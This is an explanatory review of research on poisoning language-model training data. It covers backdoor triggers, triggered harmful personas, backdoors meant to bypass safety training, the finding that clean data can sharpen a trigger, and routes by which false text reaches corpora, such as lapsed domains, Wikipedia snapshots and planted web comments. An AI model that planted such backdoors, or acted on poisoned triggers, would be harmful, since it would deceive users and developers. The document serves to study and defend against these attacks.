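Besides the screen's sensitivity, a hospital would need to know its false-alarm rate, which NYU Langone doesn't give. Suppose that one answer in 100 is harmful and that the screen wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 92 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. Screening also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it limits the damage without removing the false association.

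### Preference shifts from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters

Graf and colleagues measured how a false preference changes with the poison rate and model size. They chose three pairs of companies (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions with answers for each pair. The answers always favoured the first company, for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of each pair's questions and answers into the training text and used the other 20 as the test.

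The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. For each test question, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the first company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, before and after instruction tuning on clean examples.

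| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

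At the lowest poison rate, the effect before instruction tuning was nearly four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but the largest model also trained on more poison. It trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 poisoned tokens. The smallest trained on about 2.6 billion, which gives only 26,000. If each planted answer with its question was about 50 tokens long, each of the 40 appeared about 13 times in the smallest model's training and about 260 times in the largest's. Within a single column of the table, the number of poisoned tokens and the model size rise together, so we can't tell from one column whether larger models are more vulnerable.

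Comparing different columns avoids part of this problem, because some models had nearly the same poison count at poison rates that differed by a factor of ten.

| Smaller model | Shift before tuning | Larger model | Shift before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, 260,000 poisoned tokens | 9.5 | 709 million, 280,000 poisoned tokens | 11.1 |
| 150 million, 600,000 poisoned tokens | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 520,000 poisoned tokens | 11.2 |
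| 65 million, 2.6 million poisoned tokens | 18.6 | 709 million, 2.8 million poisoned tokens | 17.6 |
| 150 million, 6.0 million poisoned tokens | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 5.2 million poisoned tokens | 18.7 |

The larger model in each row trained on nine to eleven times as much clean text. In three of the four rows, the two models' shifts differ by no more than two points. In the fourth, the larger model's shift is about five points smaller. The poison count therefore predicts the effect fairly well here too, although these claims have no trigger.

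This is somewhat surprising, because more web text should also include more text about Renault and Airbus, which lowers the poison's share of the text about those companies. There are at least two possible explanations. Web pages about these companies may rarely answer the kind of question in the test, such as which brand is better for rural driving, so even the largest corpus may have contained few competing answers. Or the extra clean text may have weakened the poison, but the larger model learned enough from each exposure to make up for it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every model with more clean text was also larger. Separating them would require models of one size, trained on different amounts of text about the same companies.

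The effect also levels off. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift was between 18 and 21 points at every size, even though the poison count grew twentyfold. In the largest model, raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% barely increased the shift. Even the most heavily poisoned models preferred the planted company at most about three quarters of the time.

### What later training removes

Most people use post-trained models, so an effect that post-training removes matters less to them. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning removed most of the false preference, particularly in the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. In models with at least 709 million parameters, the remaining shifts were between 0.9 and 3.3 points. The test used only three pairs of companies, so differences of that size may not mean much.

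The format of the planted text mattered little before tuning. Graf and colleagues wrote the same kind of content as user-assistant conversations, as questions and answers, and as plain paragraphs without labels. In the largest model, each format shifted the preference by 18 to 19 points. After tuning, the two labelled formats kept a shift of about two points, while the unlabelled one had none. A false claim in ordinary prose may therefore be easier to remove than one that looks like a chatbot's answer, though the difference is small.

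False beliefs persisted more in the study by Zhang and colleagues than in the one by Graf and colleagues. They were still measurable after supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues used more per comparison. At the 0.1% rate, their largest model had 52 million poisoned tokens about a single pair of companies, while Zhang and colleagues used an average of one million per comparison. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in the conversation formats of five existing chatbots. Either difference might matter, but neither study tested this.

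Behaviours with a trigger also varied in how well they survived. After both steps, some of Zhang and colleagues' models still answered nearly every prompt containing the trigger with gibberish. A backdoor that made models repeat their prompts also persisted, and it was more effective in the larger models. But a backdoor intended to bypass safety training had no measurable effect on how often the models gave unsafe answers. Its trigger still changed their output, often into incoherent text, so post-training had not completely erased the association. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour properly.

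Souly and colleagues did not put the models from their main experiment through realistic post-training. They ran a smaller test on the models that switched to German, training them further on new examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

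These examples directly addressed the unwanted behaviour, unlike ordinary clean data. In the Llama experiment, it took 100,000 ordinary examples after the poison to nearly eliminate a different backdoor. This suggests that relevant clean data is far more effective, although the models and behaviours were different. Using relevant data also assumes that the developer knows which behaviour to correct, and an attacker would try to keep that hidden.

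### Why the number needed hardly grows

The simplest explanation for the near-constant counts is that the clean text does not compete with the poison. In theory, adding text without the trigger still leaves gibberish following every appearance of the trigger, which fits the results for gibberish after a rare phrase. But Souly and colleagues describe no runs in which clean documents also contained the trigger, so they did not measure how much competition would change the number of poisoned documents needed. The results of Graf and colleagues are harder to explain this way, unless web text hardly ever addresses the questions in their test.

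Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned document. Chang and colleagues found that invented facts had a larger immediate effect on a model with seven billion parameters than on one with one billion. In most pretraining experiments the larger model also has the larger corpus, so faster learning could offset the dilution of the poison by clean data. Souly and colleagues propose this, but it remains a conjecture for backdoors and cannot fully explain their results. The attack worked about as well when they kept the model at 600 million or two billion parameters and increased the training text fourfold. It also worked about as well in fine-tuning when they gave a single model a hundred times as much clean data.

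The third explanation is slow forgetting. A larger corpus leaves a longer gap between poisoned documents, during which the model can lose some of what it learned. With 250 poisoned documents, the average gap in the standard run was about 48 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about 1 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the time since the model saw a passage removed about a quarter of the original gain from it. At that speed, a gap twenty times as long would remove about a third of the gain. That loss is much smaller than the twentyfold fall in the poison's share of the data suggests, and faster learning in the larger model could offset it.

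The studies measured the slow decline of both invented facts and the Pythia backdoor, but not how much a model forgot between two of the 250 documents. Applying the figures to the main experiment is therefore conjecture, as is the suggestion that a fixed number of poisoned updates matters. The theory of Halder and colleagues doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it predicts the loss of quality on clean text, not whether a trigger works.

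If slow forgetting is important, the number of poisoned documents needed may begin to grow at a larger scale. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the one used for Llama 3.1 405B, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average. By Chang and colleagues' estimate for exact copies, less than a tenth of the gain from one document would remain when the model reached the next. That estimate is an extrapolation for invented facts in a smaller model, and a backdoor may fade more slowly. But it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough for a model of that size, even for a behaviour as simple as writing gibberish.

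## Fine-tuning experiments: how clean data can sharpen a false association

In some fine-tuning experiments, a few thousand poisoned examples had no visible effect until researchers added clean examples, and then a backdoor appeared. This happened even though the clean examples never contained the trigger and so left the backdoor's conditional share at 100%. Clean examples seem to matter because a training example has many features, and a model can connect a behaviour to the wrong one. Earlier studies of fine-tuning had already shown how easily models make this mistake.

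### A name that made reviews positive

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training set had about 500 examples for each of ten classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive or a comment toxic. In five of the tasks, the researchers placed 20 to 400 poisoned examples, in which a negative text containing the name "James Bond" was labelled as positive. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, using negative texts with the name inserted.

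With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, the three-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive, even though the test tasks had contained no poisoned examples. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

The association could also arise from correctly labelled examples. When the poisoned examples were positive texts about James Bond labelled as positive, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

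The three-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest one. Gleave and Pelrine later tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and also found that larger models were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. But the effect of size depends on the behaviour the poisoning targets. In a second experiment by Wan and colleagues, the name was meant to spoil the answer to any task, and the smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points while the largest model's fell by 25.0.

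That experiment also varied how many tasks contained poison while keeping the total at 756 examples. With two poisoned tasks, inserting the name lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With 36 poisoned tasks, the drop was at least 42.9 points. A plausible reason is that a model can connect the bad answers to the tasks when there are only two, but when there are 36, the name is the obvious feature they share.

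Wan and colleagues observed that models learned the poison later than the ordinary examples, and they tried two remedies based on this. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the error rate from 92.8% to 21.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. The second remedy was to remove the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss after two passes, which eliminated half the poison. A model retrained on the remaining data made the error 35.2% of the time. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of it would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

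### Sentence structure as a cue

Sentence structure can be a misleading cue, just as a word can. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sentence templates, which are fixed sequences of parts of speech. In their opening example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

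To control what a model could learn, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own deliberately vague template. The country template, for example, described a place only as having a fundamental association with a country. They then tested the models with a template from another kind of fact.

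| Parameters | Usual template | Usual template, with antonyms | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The figures show the share of facts the models completed correctly. Reversing the meaning of the sentence made almost no difference, while changing its structure roughly halved the number of correct answers, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. But structure alone was not enough. With random words in the usual template, the models were right at most 24% of the time, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

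Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models, using tasks from a public instruction dataset. When the template changed, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. These results are weaker evidence, partly because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that GPT-4o trained on this dataset. The test also counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so some of the drop comes from how the templates were sorted.

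In the controlled experiment, no training example used the genre template to state a country, so the data gave the model no way to separate the subject from the sentence structure. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentences within each subject, which would supply the missing contrast. That contrast should help a model find the real cue, but if the cue is a trigger that somebody planted, it would help the model learn the trigger.

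### Number lists that teach German

Clarke and colleagues tested this with subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's output even though that output has no visible connection to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so these poisoned examples contained no German. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote the clean lists for users with other names or none. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as its favourite colour.

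A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. After training on the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and 0% of the time otherwise. The rate rose as the researchers added more clean lists.

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from the longer training that the larger mixture required. When they trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps, the model still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%, and they were about as common for two names the model had never seen as for Michael. Repetition was not essential either, since a model that saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists only once each reached a rate of 84.0%.

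In another series, the training set always had 30,000 lists and only the poisoned fraction changed. The rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A repeat gave 36.7% for that mixture and a peak at 35% poisoned, so the rise and fall are more reliable than the exact peak rate. The four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, and its rate went from 0% to 98.7% when the researchers added clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones.

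### Bird names and mislabelled digits

Subliminal learning works only if both models start from the same weights, so the effect might have been limited to that method. Clarke and colleagues therefore took their next training answers from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). In the poisoned examples, Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer was a name no longer in use. In the clean examples, James or Alice asked, and the answer was a name people still use.

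Previous research had found that fine-tuning on the old names could make a model answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. After fine-tuning on 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B did this in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised that rate to 71.9%, while the rate for James and Alice stayed at or below 6.1%. With the clean examples added, Gemma's rate for Michael was 77.3%. A control run with Gemma used the same training set size and number of steps but only 100 poisoned examples. The rate was 7.7%, so neither the clean examples nor the extra steps could produce the persona without enough poisoned examples.

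The persona rates are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that it had accepted in related Gemma runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Many of the others contained old-fashioned fragments. Those fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the link to the name is more reliable than the percentages.

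The third experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues poisoned its training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all labelled 7 and marked with a white patch in the bottom right corner. Every training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the network classified 60.5% of the patched images as 7, and at most 0.3% of images without the patch.

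This experiment has the best controls. Half of the unpoisoned images had a patch in the bottom left corner, so the network could not treat every patch as a sign of a 7. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, which shows that the kind of clean data mattered and not its amount. All runs took the same number of steps, so the network saw each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean images and only about eight times with them, yet it learned more about the patch when the clean images were included.

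A related experiment tested a harmful trait using 970 short tasks. The poisoned examples opened with an instruction that the assistant's only goal was to pass the grading script, and the assistant then exploited the way its work would be graded. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a standard instruction to be helpful. Clarke and colleagues then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful answers, such as assuring a worried relative that button batteries are safe to swallow. With only poisoned examples, 6.7% of answers under the grading instruction were harmful, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When clean examples replaced four fifths of the poisoned ones, the rate was 15.7% under the grading instruction and 4.5% under the standard one. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, and reporting each run at its worst point in training inflated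 the rates slightly. As before, every run had the same number of steps.

### Why the contrast matters

In the poisoned number lists, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name Michael, so either could account for the trait in these examples. The task is far more prominent because it takes up most of the prompt and all of the answer. The model can therefore fit the data with a small change to how it responds to number lists, whereas relying on the name would require a large change to how it responds to that one name. An ordinary question contains no number list, so the model answers it as usual. Adding clean lists, which have the same task without the trait, rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

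In the digit experiment, a network trained only on the poisoned images classified 83.5% of images of 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch, because it had connected the label to the shapes of the digits instead of the patch. The patch affected the other digits only after training on clean images of 0 to 4 had removed that connection. This resembles gradient starvation, in which one useful cue keeps a network from learning another.

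Clarke and colleagues describe the process with ridge regression, a way of fitting coefficients to data that also penalises large ones. Let θ be the size of the trait in the poisoned examples. The model accounts for a part t of it by the task and a part g by the trigger. On average, the fit minimises

n_p × (θ − t − g)² + q × n_c × t² + a × t² + c × g²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The penalty a measures how hard it is for training to connect the trait to the task, and c measures how hard it is to connect the trait to the trigger. Both are measured in examples, and a is much smaller than c because the task is the more prominent feature.

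At the minimum, a small change in t or g makes no difference to the total, which requires

n_p × (θ − t − g) = (a + q × n_c) × t = c × g

Let L be g/θ, the fraction of the trait that the model connects to the trigger and therefore shows when an ordinary question contains it. Solving the equations gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

For an illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3.

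| Clean examples | q | c/(a + q × n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100,000, same task | 1 | 0.015 | 0.76 |
| 100,000, loosely similar task | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000, unrelated | 0 | 30 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, the fit attributes about 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to the trigger. With 100,000 matching examples, it attributes 76% to the trigger and about 1% to the task, and the penalties leave the rest unexplained. The value of 0.76 is close to the measured rate of 72.0%, but this does not confirm the fit, because the constants were not estimated from the experiment and L is not a percentage of answers.

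The formula matches the general shape of the results: it rises as matching clean data increases, and when the total amount of data is fixed, it is low when the data is nearly all clean or nearly all poisoned. With a fixed total and a perfectly matching clean task, it should peak at 50% poison, but the experiments with number lists peaked at about a third. A lower value of q would move the peak, although the clean prompts in those experiments matched about as closely as possible.

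Measurements of the model's internal activity are consistent with this explanation. The researchers first measured how far Qwen's activity shifts when it is told to answer in German, which was 736 units on their scale. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, activity shifted in the same direction by 100 units for questions that mentioned Michael and 51 for those with other names, too little to affect its answers. After training on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, activity shifted by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

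According to the formula, poisoned data alone should never teach the trigger, however much of it there is. Some results do not fit this. Gemma, trained only on poisoned lists, answered Michael in German in up to 76.0% of cases after 100,000 lists and in every case after 200,000. Clarke and colleagues also got Qwen to learn the trigger from 30,000 poisoned lists alone by adding the name after the German-instructed model had written the lists. Clarke and colleagues regard the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

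### What removes or weakens the effect

When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the models gave no German answers in any of the nine settings tested, some with clean lists and some without. In some of these settings, the rate had exceeded 90% with the names. If no feature distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones, the clean lists simply contradict them.

The kind of clean data also matters a great deal.

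| Experiment | Clean data | Trait shown with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Number lists | 33.6% |
| Number lists | Half number lists, half general instructions | 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers |
| Number lists | General instructions | 0% |
| Bird names | Modern names of the same birds | 60.1% |
| Bird names | Old names of other birds, still in use | 39.8% |
| Bird names | General instructions | At most 0.5% |
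| Graded tasks | Ordinary answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Graded tasks | General instructions | 9.7% |
| Graded tasks | Mathematical word problems | 6.0% |

General instructions had no effect on their own in the experiments with lists and birds, but they had some in the experiments with graded tasks, where the poison alone gave 6.7%. The graded tasks were short requests, such as writing a poem or a function, and a general instruction dataset contains many similar requests. A developer who mixes in a standard dataset might therefore provide the contrast by accident.

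The effect also does not appear when there are too few poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen did not learn the false association from 400 poisoned ones, while 500 were sometimes enough and 1,500 gave a rate of 70.0%. Results near this limit are erratic. Three sets of runs with 500 poisoned lists produced average peak rates of about 21%, 10% and 3%.

The limit seems to depend on how many poisoned lists are in each batch. Training on 500 poisoned lists began to work when a batch contained roughly one of them on average. It never worked with small batches, even though those runs had many more steps. Past this limit, adding clean lists weakens the effect, as ordinary dilution would. With 500 poisoned lists, the two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, and the two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, even 400,000 clean ones did not remove the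 effect. Souly and colleagues also found that the density of poison in a batch affects how quickly a model learns a backdoor, though in their experiments high density made each example less useful.

The training algorithm matters too. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, which uses the same learning rate for every weight, Gemma never answered in German at any of three learning rates. In the bird experiment with Qwen, plain gradient descent produced the 19th-century persona in about a tenth of answers, but no more often for Michael than for other names. Those runs may not have trained long enough.

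Finally, clean examples can contain the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested this in models trained to show an unwanted trait, such as flattery, only under one instruction. Replacing 5%, 25% or 50% of the answers under that instruction with clean ones weakened the trait there in every setup. These replacements lower the share of triggered examples that show the trait, whereas clean answers without the trigger leave that share unchanged and make the trigger easier to identify.

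### When clean data weakens the poison after all

Clarke and colleagues discuss three earlier studies in which clean data had a different effect. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned human ratings of chatbot answers, which developers use in a later training stage, and could not create a general backdoor when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait. Betley and colleagues (2025) used 90 poisoned examples to train a model to adopt a persona. When trained on these examples alone, the model adopted the persona with or without the trigger. When 3,000 harmless examples were added to the training data, it adopted the persona only when the trigger was present.

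These results conflict less than they seem to. If nothing in the prompt separates the two sources, as in the mixtures without names, training on clean examples can only correct the trait itself. That may be what happened in the study by Schrodi and colleagues. If a trigger separates the sources, clean data can remove the trait from responses to ordinary prompts but leave it in responses to prompts with the trigger. The number-list experiment differs from Betley's persona experiment mainly in its starting point, because its poison alone had no visible effect on ordinary questions.

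In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues produced both outcomes with the same data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice and counted harmful answers to general questions. The trigger was an opening instruction that described the assistant as malicious, and the clean data consisted of 30,000 general instructions.

| Trigger on the poisoned examples | Clean data | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
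|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| No | Yes | – | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |

When the poisoned examples contained no trigger, adding clean data brought the rate of harmful answers nearly back to the original model's 4.8%. When they did contain one, a test on ordinary questions would look equally reassuring, but the model still gave harmful answers about half the time when the trigger was present. The clean data did not create this backdoor. In separate runs without clean data, models trained on at least 200 poisoned examples containing the trigger already gave harmful answers at least 44.0% of the time when it was present.

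The sharpening effect is therefore a special case, and nobody knows how common it is outside the laboratory. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note that they used small models and datasets they had constructed. Apart from the digit network, they trained adapters in nearly all the experiments. Adapters are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead, it learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs but then lost the behavior in six. They did not test pretraining, where a corpus contains far more kinds of text and the poison may be much sparser in each batch.

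The experiments with language models also taught habits and personas rather than fabricated facts. A web page with a false claim about knuckles usually has no trigger, and accurate pages contradict the claim directly, so these results don't suggest that adding accurate pages would make a model more likely to repeat the claim. The risk is greater when the false texts share a feature that the accurate ones lack, such as a site's standard layout. A model might then learn to repeat the claim mainly where that feature appears. This is an extrapolation that no study has tested with factual claims.

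### Why checking one part of the data can miss the effect

A developer who received the 5,000 poisoned number lists from an outside supplier would find nothing wrong by reading them, because they contain only ordinary numbers. A test model fine-tuned on them alone would answer every question in English. The clean lists would pass the same checks. Only a model trained on both sets would answer in German when a question mentioned Michael, and the developer would notice only by asking such a question.

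The harm therefore can't be assigned to either dataset alone. Removing high-loss examples, as Wan and colleagues did, might also fail, because a copy of the same model wrote the poisoned lists, so they may be no harder to predict than the clean ones. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that tracing a trait back to training documents is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

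This situation could arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train a new model on the output of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if the model that wrote the medical examples had an unwanted trait, the new model could learn to show that trait only on medical questions, because the other models' examples lacked it. Tests on other subjects would not detect the problem.

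They propose removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Doing so could also reduce what a model learns from good sources, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a tag on useful text helped a model store more of it. The same kind of label might also let a model learn a bad source's habits as a backdoor. Evaluating the model after training on the full mixture avoids the problem of judging each part separately, but the evaluation has to include prompts that resemble each source, and a trigger as ordinary as a first name would be easy to leave out.

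## Measurements of the web: how much false text reaches a training set

In the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments, researchers put false text directly into the training data. On the public web, a false page must pass several steps before it reaches a corpus, and most pages fail at one of them. The usual steps check whether a page is available, readable, in the right language and different from other pages, but not whether its claims are true.

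### From a web page to a corpus

A false claim on a web page, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, can reach a training set only after a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, fetches the page. Many developers use page collections from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, and some add pages from other suppliers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a starting collection of 245 billion raw pages from such sources.

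Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a robots.txt file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Crawling can therefore raise the share of text about current events that is false, because it misses more of the accurate pages.

Next, an extraction program removes menus, buttons and other page elements and keeps the main text. In *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of these programs, Resiliparse let through 22.8% of the unwanted passages and Trafilatura let through 6.6%. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), Trafilatura is designed to capture readers' comments, lists and tables, while the older jusText focuses on full sentences.

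A language filter then estimates which language the text is in, and heuristic filters check it using simple counts. For a model that covers 34 European languages, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) removed documents that were very short or had unusual proportions of punctuation, capital letters or digits. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The knuckle page would pass all of these checks if it were written in ordinary prose and nobody had copied it.

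The last common step is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by its resemblance to examples the developers chose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes using instructions with answers, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum as examples of good text, and general web pages as examples of poor text. A classifier trained this way cannot distinguish true explanations from false ones that are equally clear.

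Quality scores can also change how many times a false page appears in the training set. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the text on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. A false page in that top 5% would then appear seven times.

Most pipelines share this design. *FLUX* (2026) sorts the text that developers want to remove into noise and "semantically weak content", and neither category covers a well-written false article. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared four well-known pipelines with their own and judged that two do not address factual accuracy and two capture it partially.

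Gan and colleagues' pipeline is a partial exception because its quality score includes accuracy. They had several large language models rate a sample of documents, then trained a model with 300 million parameters to imitate the ratings. This may catch a claim that contradicts what the large models learned in training. It would probably miss a misconception they also learned, or an invented fact about a subject their training didn't cover.

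### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that an outsider could alter web-scale datasets. They relied on one weakness in image collections and another in text collections.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever owns an address can change what later users receive, and an address can change owners when its registration lapses. The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. They bought some lapsed addresses to count visitors and served no images from them. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have affected.

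The other weakness concerns the full copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, which builders of text corpora use. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do preserves it permanently. Carlini and colleagues calculated from past edit records that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English copy. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure well below that. The median estimate for the other languages they examined was 8.2%.

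They also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the lapsed addresses. They found one address in one dataset where both the owner and the images had changed, and it was serving advertisements. They found none in a much larger dataset.

In response to the findings, maintainers added cryptographic hashes to six datasets. These are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. The most popular download program gained an option to check them. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

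Checking hashes can discard usable images, because images also change for harmless reasons such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images still online. A hash also doesn't help if the content was false when the maintainer first collected it, as is usual for a web page that repeats a myth.

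For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying the release of each copy to give editors time to correct it. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism editors catch from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original version and no editors who review changes.

### Counting text by source

Nobody can check every statement in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so some studies count text by its source. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus, and its multilingual version for articles from state media. These outlets range from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to ones under government control, so the count measures exposure to governments' views, not how much of the text is false.

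In English, state media supplied 0.19% of the pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. But the share of that text from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Most of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked crawlers, which is consistent with the findings on robots.txt. Those shares use the outlets' 2025 classifications for every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

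State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and in both languages more than half of these state media pages came from controlled outlets.

The corpora also contain many repeats. The researchers counted 118 million articles, but only 58 million would remain if FineWeb removed duplicates across all its crawls instead of only within each one. A false article that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus several times and raise the poison count.

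Counting by web address misses articles that other sites republish. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for matching text instead. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open corpus, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. By comparison, state media addresses account for only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb. The corpora differ, but republished articles probably explain part of the gap.

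Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%, about fifteen times the rate for the whole corpus. A question about a Chinese leader draws on the documents where state material is most concentrated.

### A planted comment in one open pipeline

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a web page would reach a corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page has public comments, that extraction keeps an added comment, and that the page then passes the filters.

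Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl collection and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they worked on saved copies and replaced existing comments with planted ones. They then ran the copies through the extraction program and filters used for Olmo 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter.

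0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Applied to the original sample, the percentages give these approximate numbers.

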